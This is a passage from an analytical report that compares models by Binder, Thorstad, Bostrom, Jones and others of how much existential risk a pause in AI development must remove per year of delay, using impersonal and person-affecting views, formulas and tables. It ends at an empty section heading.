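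Some of the background risk comes from AI itself. Ord points out that language models make it easier for malicious people to learn how to engineer and release pathogens, and that AI is speeding up biology, which leaves less time to prepare for new dangers. A pause that stopped models from improving at biology would slow both trends. If it cut the risk of engineered pandemics by a third while it lasted, the existential risk from delay would fall from 0.094 to 0.083 percentage points a year. The reduction depends on the terms of the pause, since this danger would keep growing if developers stopped short of superintelligence but continued to release better biology models.

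### Choosing the launch date

Binder's model also gives the best time to launch. Let *S*(*t*) be the probability that humanity survives until time *t* without superintelligence, and let *q*(*t*) be the probability that a system launched at time *t* is safe, so that *q* = 1 − *p*. Binder assumes that a safe system lets humanity achieve its full potential and an unsafe one causes extinction. The probability of a good outcome is then *S* · *q*. Survival falls at the rate *h*, which means d*S*/d*t* = −*hS*, and so

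d(*Sq*)/d*t* = *S* · (*q*′ − *hq*),

where *q*′ is the yearly improvement in the chance of a safe launch. Waiting helps while *q*′ is larger than *hq*, and the best moment comes when *q*′/*q* = *h*. Because *q* cannot exceed 1, waiting always helps as long as safety improves by more than *h* a year. On the other hand, if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should launch eventually however dangerous the system is, since it would otherwise be sure to go extinct in the end.

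In Binder's worked case, the transition risk shrinks by 10% of its current size each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, close to Ord's total. Then *q*′ = 0.1*p*, and the best moment comes when 0.1*p* = 0.001(1 − *p*). This gives *p* = 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Humanity should wait until the transition risk has fallen to 1% and then launch. If the risk starts at 10%, this takes 23 years:

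| Years waited | Transition risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 1.0% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Launching 13 years before or 27 years after the best date is less than two points worse than launching on it. But waiting a century is hardly better than launching immediately, because it replaces nearly all of the transition risk with an almost equal risk of another catastrophe.

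The gain shrinks quickly if safety research is slow. If research removes only 2% of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to end the pause is when the risk reaches 4.8%. Starting from 10%, that takes 37 years and raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 91.8%. If research removes less than about 0.9% of the remaining risk each year, no pause is worth starting. At 0.9%, a 10% risk falls by 0.09 percentage points in the first year, the same threshold as before.

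The answer is different if transition risk falls steadily. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would remove about one percentage point, though he calls these estimates very uncertain. One point a year is always more than *hq* when *h* is 0.1%, so under Binder's condition the pause should last the full 50 years, until no transition risk is left. Over those 50 years, the chance of another kind of existential catastrophe would be a little under 5%. The best length for a pause therefore depends heavily on whether the last few points of transition risk are as easy to remove as the first.

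Binder's model also assumes a single decision-maker who cares about all of humanity. A government mostly concerned with its own survival faces a larger *h*, because a nuclear war could destroy it without ending the human species. If it put that danger at 1% a year, it would launch under the same formula once the transition risk fell to 9%. Binder concludes that sharing a safety technique could therefore do harm. If a new method cut the transition risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch immediately, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk reached 1%.

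### A pause of 10 million years

Opponents of a pause have asked effective altruists whether they take Bostrom's figure literally and would support a 10-million-year pause, if feasible, to cut existential risk by one percentage point. Such a pause would not be worthwhile with any realistic background risk. At Ord's rate of 0.094% a year, humanity's chance of surviving 10 million years is about 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. Even if the only danger were natural causes, with a risk of one in a million a year, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

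A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* puts the lifespan of a typical species at one to ten million years. Even at the upper end, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a 10-million-year pause. The pause would lose 63% of the future in expectation, so it could be worthwhile only if the transition risk were above 63%. For a one-percentage-point reduction in transition risk to justify the pause, background risk would have to be below about one in a billion per year. A civilisation spread over many star systems might get it that low, but one confined to Earth could not escape natural hazards.

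Bostrom's claim still holds because it is about a net reduction in existential risk. A 10-million-year pause would raise the total risk almost to certainty, so it could not achieve the one-point reduction meant to justify it, and it would violate his rule of minimising existential risk. The critics' question is harder if humanity is guaranteed to survive the pause. The delay would then lose only 0.18% of the reachable galaxies, which is worth much less than a one-point reduction in risk. Anyone who still refuses the trade must either discount later lives or give extra weight to people who are alive now.

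### Risk that continues after the transition

All these calculations treat a safe transition as the end of existential risk. The Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad asks what happens if high risk continues for good. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord, in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction, and extinction leaves nothing. Counting each century only if humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

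*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If existential risk stays at 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk stays at 0.1%.

Thorstad concludes from this that cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. The higher risk allows a larger cut in percentage points, but it leaves a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel. If the cut is a fixed number of points, only the second effect remains, so a pessimist about existential risk should value a one-point cut less than an optimist does.

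At Ord's overall estimate of a one in six existential risk per century, humanity can expect six centuries' worth of value, including the present century, if it survives this one. Removing one percentage point of risk is then worth 0.06 of a century, or about six years, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years.

Later centuries could be worth more than ours, and Thorstad tests several kinds of growth. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth lowers it by two percentage points. This cut is worth 4.5 times the value of our century if the value of a century grows with the square of time. It is worth 60.5 times if value grows with the cube, as it might when settlers spread through space in all directions at a constant speed. If the risk is 0.2% per century, a cut of a tenth is only a fiftieth of a percentage point, but under quadratic growth it is worth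 49,950 times the value of our century. With constant value and a 20% risk, even cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth only five ninths of the value of our century.

The model doesn't include superintelligence, so treating six years as a limit on pauses requires a further assumption. Delay would lose nothing if life after superintelligence were no better than life now and just as dangerous. Suppose instead that a year after superintelligence is worth many times a year today, and that the risk stays at one in six per century before and after. A year of delay then loses one of these better years out of an expected 600, or 0.17%, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about six years. If years after superintelligence are only twice as good as years today, it justifies twelve.

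Risks that persist after the transition to superintelligence don't change how much transition risk a pause must remove to offset the background risk during it, as long as most of the future's value still lies after the transition. Suppose that the background risk during a pause is 0.09 percentage points a year, and that superintelligence brings permanent new dangers, such as wars between AIs, which make the future shorter and less valuable. A failed transition and a pandemic during the pause would destroy the same future, so the lower value reduces both losses equally. Each year of pause must still remove 0.09 points of transition risk.

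Lasting risk does make both dangers less important relative to other concerns. In the simple model, lowering this century's risk by one trillionth of its size is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. Similarly, any benefits that a pause withholds from people now alive matter much more when weighed against a future of six centuries than against one of a billion years.

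### Whether the danger passes

According to Thorstad, a pessimist's best reply is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. He takes the name for this hypothesis, the "time of perils", from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, a report on how far the hypothesis supports prioritizing existential risk, describes it as important among people concerned with such risks.

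Thorstad models it as *N* centuries at a high risk *r*, followed by a permanent low risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) · *V*,

where *V* is the value of the safe future. The first part can never exceed one century, so nearly everything depends on the second, which is large only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. Take a 20% risk cut by a tenth again, and suppose that the later risk is 0.01% per century. The cut is worth 160 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 82 if it lasts five, and three if it lasts twenty. With a later risk of 1%, even a two-century period gives only 1.6. To make one point worth 10 million years again, the danger would have to end within this century and the later risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century.

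Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a drop and finds each of them weak. The first is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad objects that neither explains how wisdom would cut risk by several orders of magnitude. The second is that nations might come to act as one, but a nation with a twentieth of the world's population would then have only twenty times as many people to protect as it does now. The third is Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. In his economic model, risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and that it assumes societies spend their resources in the best way. Technologies meant for safety can also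 be dangerous. Ord and others oppose research into deflecting asteroids because people would be more likely to use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

The third reason is that settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. Thorstad accepts that they would protect against natural dangers, but those are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. A pandemic could spread between planets in the solar system, and colonists on Mars could hardly stop a superintelligence that controlled Earth. Settlements light years apart might be safe from one another's disasters, but he expects these to be millennia away.

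Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks, and says in a footnote that a proper answer would take more space than an article allows. This is the central case for a pause in AI development, because the calculation already assumes that a safe superintelligence would end other dangers. A safe superintelligence would also weaken his objection to space settlement, since Armstrong and Sandberg's plan has machines leaving for other galaxies within decades. His article therefore gives little reason to think that risk would stay high after a safe transition, though it does show how low the risk would have to fall.

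Commenters on Thorstad's forum post dispute his starting point. One argues that the probability of extinction should fall as civilisation grows, since more independent groups would have to fail at once, and that a richer society has good reason to spend more on survival. Thorstad replies that surviving for very long periods requires risk to keep falling exponentially, and fast enough, and that someone has to explain why it would. A second commenter argues that risk cannot always have been as high as 20% a century, or we would not be here. If it is high now, the rise is either permanent or temporary, and the commenter sees no reason to favour a permanent one. A third replies that Thorstad doubts only a short dangerous period followed by very low risk, which is a small part of the temporary case, and that a steady upward trend or rare sudden jumps in risk would favour lasting danger. The second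 commenter conceded part of this but did not accept that the odds against a lasting fall in risk are extreme.

Odds like these matter because the possible futures differ so much in length. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a constant risk of one in six per century, and a 10% chance to a danger that ends this century and leaves a risk of one in ten million per century. Removing one percentage point of risk would be worth about a million years of present-day civilisation, almost all of it from the less likely case. That value falls below a thousand years only if they are more than 99.99% sure that the danger will last. They can avoid this conclusion by refusing to let unlikely but enormous futures determine the answer, but that also means giving up the expected-value reasoning behind Bostrom's original figure.

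## The exchange rate if only people alive today count

On the person-affecting view, a catastrophe is bad because it kills people who are alive now, and delay is bad because some of them will die before superintelligence can save them. The length of humanity's future doesn't matter. Both losses fall on people alive today, so the exchange rate depends mainly on how fast they are dying.

### A year of deaths

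Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.76% of the about 8.2 billion people alive. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would give everyone who lives to see it the same long and healthy life. Then a person who dies during a pause loses as much as a person who dies in a catastrophe, so we can weigh the pause by counting deaths.

The yearly loss from delay is therefore 0.76%. If the transition risk is small, a pause must remove 0.76 percentage points of risk for each year it lasts, and at a transition risk of 10% it must remove 0.69. Removing one point makes up for about 16 months of delay, compared with 11 years if the only loss is exposure to other existential risks. Those other risks, such as an engineered pandemic, also threaten people alive today, but at Ord's estimates they raise the yearly loss only from 0.76 to 0.85 points.

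The figure assumes that superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths and that nothing else would prevent them first. If ordinary medicine was going to halve the death rate anyway, a one-year pause would lead to half as many additional deaths. The figure would be the same if cures took ten years to reach everyone, because a one-year pause would still add a year of deaths, though in a later year.

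### Launching now or never

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives this view its fullest treatment. He limits it to people who already exist and to what he calls mundane considerations, so he leaves out aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also leaves the impersonal view for later work. Within these limits, he compares humanity to a heart patient who will die soon without a dangerous operation, but who may die at once or live for many more years if they have it. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette stays alive.

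His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate a person lives another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

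(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%.

The cut-off depends on the size of the gain. Bostrom calculates that it would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, or 67% if better medicine and greater wealth also made each year twice as good. He considers 1,400 years cautious because it ignores any reduction in the accidents and illnesses that kill young people.

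With a cut-off of 97%, someone who puts the risk at 90% should prefer an immediate launch to a permanent ban. But they could still support a pause, since waiting a few years for safer methods may be better than either option. This is why the patient in Bostrom's analogy also asks whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

### The exchange rate in Bostrom's model

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assigns everyone a constant yearly death rate *m*₀ before superintelligence and a lower one, *m*₁, after a successful launch. These are 1/40, or 2.5%, and 1/1,400, or 0.07%. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a constant proportional rate *r*, so that at time *t* it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). The expected years of life remaining to a person alive today are then

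*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The exchange rate follows from asking what one more year of waiting does when the transition risk is *p*. A fraction *m*₀ of people die during the year, and each loses a 1 − *p* chance of 1,400 years. Everyone also lives through the year itself, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize. If the wait lowers the risk by Δ*p*, each survivor gains that much more chance of the prize. Dividing everything by 1,400 years gives the break-even condition

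Δ*p* per year = *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

This is the report's general condition for a short pause, with the death rate as the loss from delay and a small deduction for the year lived in the meantime. At a transition risk of 20%, the pause must remove 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points of risk per year. That is 2.5 times the rate obtained by counting deaths, because a constant death rate of 2.5% implies more than three times as many deaths in the first year as actually occur.

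| Transition risk | Points per year at a 0.76% death rate | Points per year at Bostrom's 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 2.18 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 1.93 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 1.18 |
| 90% | under 0.01 | 0.18 |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research removes more risk in a year than the table requires. Since it removes about *rp* a year, the best moment to launch comes when *rp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁, or when the risk has fallen to

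*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

This is nearly the same as Binder's formula from the impersonal case, with each person's yearly chance of dying in place of the yearly chance that humanity dies out. In Binder's example, humanity waited until the transition risk fell to 1%. With a 2.5% death rate and the same pace of research, it would launch when the risk was still 19%.

The time the risk takes to fall from *p*₀ to *p** is Bostrom's optimal wait:

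*t** = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* equal to 0.105. If the risk starts at 20%, it is already close to the level at which launching is best, and the formula gives a wait of 0.7 years. If it starts at 50%, the wait is 9.4 years. When the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

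Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when safety research reduces risk at a moderate rate. With a starting risk of 80%, the best wait is 14 years if research removes either 1% or 10% of the remaining risk each year, but about one year if it removes 99%, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research doesn't reduce the risk, launching immediately is best even at a starting risk of 95%. In a more elaborate version of his model, safety research speeds up once developers have a complete system to study. The best pause usually starts at that point and lasts from months to a few years.

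### How fast people now alive will die

Bostrom's death rate is too high for the years when a pause would happen. It turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 205 million deaths in the first year. The real number is 62 million, because most people alive today are young. Few of them will die in the next decade, and far more will die in the 2060s and 2070s.

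If the death rate in Bostrom's model is 0.76% instead, and nothing else changes, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to 11 years. From a starting risk of 50%, it rises from nine years to 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%.

But an annual death rate of 0.76% is too low for a long pause. People alive today grow older while they wait, and no newborns join the group to keep its death rate down. If the rate starts at 0.76% and people have an average of 40 years left, it has to rise by about 3.7% a year. It reaches 1.1% after ten years, 1.6% after 20 and 2.5% after about 32. With this rising rate and Bostrom's other assumptions, the best wait is about eight years if the starting risk is 20% and 15 years if it is 50%.

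Correcting the death rate can also change whether waiting is worthwhile. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 1% of it each year, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by half a percentage point. At Bostrom's death rate, that year must cut the risk by 1.18 points to be worthwhile, so he would launch immediately. At the real death rate, a cut of 0.31 points is enough, and on the rising curve the best wait is seven or eight years.

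The threshold for a fixed pause changes just as much. If the transition risk is 20%, a ten-year pause would have to remove 22 percentage points with a constant 2.5% death rate, which is more than the whole risk. On the rising curve, it would have to remove about seven points, or a little over a third of the risk.

Counting only people alive today also makes a plan unstable. Over a billion people will be born during a ten-year pause, and a planner who leaves them out at the start will count them by the end. A planner who intended to launch after eight years would find a younger population by then, with a death rate near 0.76% again, and would prefer to wait until about year 11. In a more worrying version that Bostrom describes, the people who control the launch are never very old or very ill, so each new group may have its own reasons to put it off, and the launch may never come. He expects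 competition between developers to prevent this unless one actor or an international body controls the timing.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom next changes his assumptions about what people want from a long life. He tests each change with his constant 2.5% death rate, so the waits below would be longer with realistic death rates.

Pure time discounting makes people less eager to launch. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years lived now, and the 40 years people ordinarily have left are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, down from 35 times without discounting, and the highest risk worth taking in a now-or-never launch falls from 97% to 44%. The break-even reduction becomes *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁ − *ρp*, where *ρ* is the discount rate. At a 20% risk and a 3% discount rate, that is 1.3 percentage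 points a year. At a 50% risk it is negative, so waiting is worthwhile even if research achieves nothing.

If life after superintelligence is also better, the case for launching early gets stronger. Doubling its quality at the same discount rate raises the cut-off to 72% and shortens the best wait. But Bostrom shows that however good that life is, people who want to maximise their chance of reaching it should still wait if the launch is dangerous enough and research is making it safer. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly progress, waiting is always better above a risk of about 34%. If the gain in quality is large enough, discounting itself starts to favour an early launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

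Finally, he assumes that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would risk death on a coin toss to double their remaining years, though someone who valued every year equally would be almost willing to. Studies of how people value length of life suggest that this effect is fairly mild, with the value of a lifespan rising with about the 0.74th power of its length. This assumption again moves the best launch date later.

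| Assumption (10% yearly safety progress) | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also life twice as good afterwards | none | 6.7 years |
| Also risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Basic model, 0.76% death rate | 11 years | 20 years |
| Basic model, death rate rising from 0.76% | 8 years | 15 years |

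For a starting risk of 20%, correcting the death rate changes the answer more than any of Bostrom's refinements does. The effect of that correction also depends on the refinements. At a constant 0.76% death rate and a 3% discount rate, the best pause is 13 years if life after superintelligence is no better than now, but only about two years if it is twice as good. So someone who expects superintelligence to make life much better, and is impatient for that, can favour a short pause even with a realistic death rate.

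In Bostrom's model with all three refinements, the launch still happens at a risk of around 18% to 21%. The pauses are short because a person with a 2.5% chance of dying each year has little reason to wait for a safer launch.

Bostrom also considers changes in the death rate. Near-superintelligent systems could raise it by spreading bioweapons or provoking wars, which would shorten the best pause. Effective anti-ageing treatments would lower it and lengthen the best pause. If people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year postponement would involve no more deaths than a wait of under ten years does now. The treatments wouldn't have to exist when the decision was made, because people who expected them would already expect to live longer. If death rates fell to 0.07% without superintelligence, the exchange rate would be slightly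 below zero, and the only reasons to hurry would be impatience and the hope of a better life.

### Who gains from speed

The average death rate hides differences between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has roughly the 0.07% death rate that Bostrom expects after superintelligence, so their break-even reduction is zero and any progress on safety makes another year of waiting worthwhile. At a transition risk of 20%, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year needs a reduction of about eight percentage points. Someone with a 50% chance needs 40 points, which is twice the entire risk, so they should want a launch today.

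Bostrom concludes that the old, the ill and the poor should generally prefer earlier launch dates than people who are young and comfortable. Poor people have less pleasant lives to lose and more to gain from abundance. He also argues that a prioritarian principle, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, favours a still earlier launch. Poor countries have younger populations, but this doesn't change the conclusion because people there still have somewhat fewer years left on average.

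The principle gives a different answer if "worse off" means having had less life. Some people think that about 70 years make a full life, and that dying before then is a misfortune while living beyond it adds little. On that view the young have the stronger claim, because a failed launch would deprive them of an ordinary lifespan, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle how much weight society should give to one person's hundredth year compared with another's thirtieth.

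People also care about their families, so a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they may accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. He first objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, after doing more than almost anyone to make people take them seriously. He expects Bostrom to disown the conclusions when challenged, by saying that he only worked out what one view implies, while readers in power treat them as advice. Häggström names Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as a reader whom Bostrom's paper might encourage.

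Bostrom does say that his analysis supports no particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. When readers raised the same complaint online, he answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He considers it part of a plausible mixture of views and studies it separately because ethics is too complicated to handle all at once. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so the view describes their behaviour better than strict impartiality between generations does. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends, provided that everyone alive enjoys the rest of their life. Bostrom's formulas require the second, stronger assumption. Other readers defended the view, noting that many people hold it out of concern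 for others, because they think helping existing people is more important than creating new ones.

Häggström's second complaint is that the model counts years of good life and ignores most of what people want. He suggests asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts that the answer would be 95%, 20% or even 1%, and he considers it a bad kind of paternalism to override such answers on the ground that people misunderstand their own interests. None of the work discussed here surveys people on this exact trade, but the objection exposes a weakness in Bostrom's model. When the choice is to launch now or never, the model's mild risk aversion lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%, and hardly anyone seems willing to accept a 93% chance of death for a very long life. Either people misjudge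 how good such a life would be, or the curve that fits choices between ordinary lifespans fails for lifespans of 1,400 years.

In Bostrom's basic model, however, launching immediately at the 95% risk in his example is best only if waiting would not make the technology safer. With 10% yearly progress in safety, the best wait from that starting risk is over 15 years.

The same difficulty appears if the losses fall on known groups. Bostrom notes that *p* can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch instead of the chance that everyone does. An offer to kill 97% of people at random now and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years would then be about as good as doing nothing, since it gives people an average of 42 more years instead of 40. Most people would find the offer monstrous. Yet a 97% chance of killing everyone gives each person the same prospects and is worse in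 one respect, because the offer leaves about 250 million people to carry on. Anyone who gives a little weight to humanity's survival should therefore find the gamble worse than the offer.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch. This requirement would not set an exchange rate, but it would give the decision to people who are mostly young and healthy, and who need a smaller reduction in risk than average to break even on a pause. The 62 million people who die each year would be outvoted on a pause, just as future generations have no say in a launch.

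Some readers of Bostrom's paper argued that death isn't the worst outcome, because the owners of a superintelligence could use it to dominate or torture everyone else. Each point of risk removed would then be worth more, so a pause would need to remove less risk to justify the same delay. Another reader asked why Bostrom treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case, when it is the most obvious other way to save the same people. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify later dates, but said that it has been slow and that treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world.

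### What economists' models add

Economists usually infer how much people value survival from choices such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses such estimates to ask how much existential risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In the United States, a typical estimate values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

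In his first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives put at risk. This holds until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which is ten here. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, so at some point society should stop running AI.

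How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, society should run it for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead levels off towards a ceiling, a common alternative that Jones also tries, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start under either assumption, because the ratio of growth to risk is five and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption.

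These results look far more cautious than Bostrom's, but they count only gains in consumption. Including longer life changes them, because lower mortality and extinction risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". A person who has all the consumption they can enjoy still gains from more years to enjoy it. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, quotes him as saying that halving mortality raises the acceptable existential risk from 4% to 25% or more.

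Bostrom's formula gives the same 25% cut-off under simple assumptions. If people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount their own future at 1% a year, the value of the rest of their life is proportional to 1/(0.01 + 0.01). Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.005 + 0.01), which is a third larger. A gamble for that gain is worth taking if the chance of losing everything is below 25%. The economists' and philosophers' approaches therefore agree about longevity, and Bostrom's cut-offs are much higher only because he assumes a 35-fold gain in lifespan instead of a doubling.

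Jones models a choice between using AI and stopping, so his model doesn't put a value on delay. A later extension does. It assumes that AI would bring 30% growth a year and a yearly existential risk of 1%, and that a six-month pause would lower that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause improved welfare only if extra consumption kept much of its value for rich people and either the discount rate was low or the pause removed the full tenth. The largest gain was about 3% of the value of the future, while losses from an unjustified pause were around 0.4%. The model leaves out longer lifespans, which are the main thing lost through delay on the person-affecting view, so it probably understates the loss from pausing for someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing.

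Spending on safety could also reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer, again counting only people alive now. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to the average person, more than a year of output per head. He supposes a 1% existential risk in ten years' time, of which spending can remove at most half, and that spending a full year's output would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

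Jones acknowledges that many of these inputs are guesses. When he drew them at random ten million times, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the draws it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In his main case, optimal spending rose to 29.5% when he added a future generation as large as the present one and valued each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today.

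A pause that removed the same third of a percentage point of risk would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about six months, even at the real death rate of 0.76%. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore want governments to spend heavily on safety research before they consider a pause, and should credit a pause only with the risk reduction that spending could not have achieved.

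## Exchange rates between the two extremes

If the only loss from delay is distant galaxies, a pause must remove about 0.00000002 percentage points of existential risk for each year it lasts. If only people alive today count, it must remove about 0.76 percentage points per year. Most people care about both the present and the future, so they need a rate between these two, and small changes in how much the future counts can change that rate a lot.

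### Rates that people have defended

In a 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that, taking everything into account, a year of delay breaks even if it removes about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk. If the only harm from delay were the deaths of people whom AI could have saved, he would lower the figure to 0.002 points.

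About 0.7% of people die each year, which is 350 times Greenblatt's lower rate. He therefore treats an existential catastrophe as about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also destroys the future. Under a strictly impersonal calculation, that multiple would be in the millions or far higher. He calls himself mostly a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the distant future, but he keeps his rate above the impersonal one because he also gives some weight to ordinary moral intuitions.

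Nearly all of Greenblatt's higher rate comes from the risk of something going wrong during the pause. He assumed that the United States, at least, had already taken strong action to make AI safe and was delaying it by many years. He guessed that each year brought a 1% chance of a shock, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that such a shock had a substantial chance of leaving worse institutions in charge of building superintelligence. If half of these shocks raised the transition risk by 20 points, the expected increase would be 1% × 50% × 20, or 0.1 points a year. That is close to the 0.09 points from Ord's background risk, but Ord's figure is the chance that another catastrophe ends humanity's prospects directly, while in Greenblatt's case humanity survives the shock and then handles AI badly.

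Another participant thought 0.1 points was very aggressive. He doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year earlier, and guessed that societies would endorse something closer to 0.01%. Greenblatt replied that governments already live with large nuclear risks that they could reduce at some cost. He also suspected that adding 0.1 points of risk to gain a year feels worse to people than failing to remove 0.1 points by waiting a year, though the trade is the same. The other participant accepted Greenblatt's higher rate once it was clear that it included shocks. On the plain trade between risk and a year of benefits, their figures of 0.002 and 0.01 points differ by a factor of five.

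Matthew Barnett thought that common sense was closer to 1% than to 0.1%. The four rates lead to very different demands on a pause, assuming a small transition risk:

| Rate (points per year) | Basis | What a ten-year pause must remove | Delay that one point repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Greenblatt, counting only deaths | 0.02 points | 500 years |
| 0.01 | Another participant's guess at what societies would endorse | 0.1 points | 100 years |
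| 0.1 | Greenblatt, all things considered | 1 point | 10 years |
| 1 | Barnett's reading of common sense | about 10 points | 1 year |

Barnett gave an example on the Effective Altruism Forum that shows how much the result depends on this choice. He supposed that AI carried a 2% existential risk and that a ten-year pause would halve it. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause, which would remove one percentage point of risk. If a pause must remove one point per year of delay, this one falls far short. If it must remove 0.1 points per year, it almost exactly breaks even, and if it must remove only 0.01, it removes ten times as much risk as it needs to. His opponent agreed that a pause is bad if it removes less than about one point a year and future lives count for nothing. But he expected a pause to remove notably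 more, which he admitted was a more controversial belief.

Barnett likewise thought he and Greenblatt disagreed mainly about facts. He doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would remove more than a tiny amount of risk, whereas Greenblatt thinks five years could halve it. If the risk were 20% and Greenblatt were right, a five-year pause would remove ten percentage points, and even at Barnett's rate it would need to remove only about four to be worth the delay.

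### What ordinary behaviour reveals

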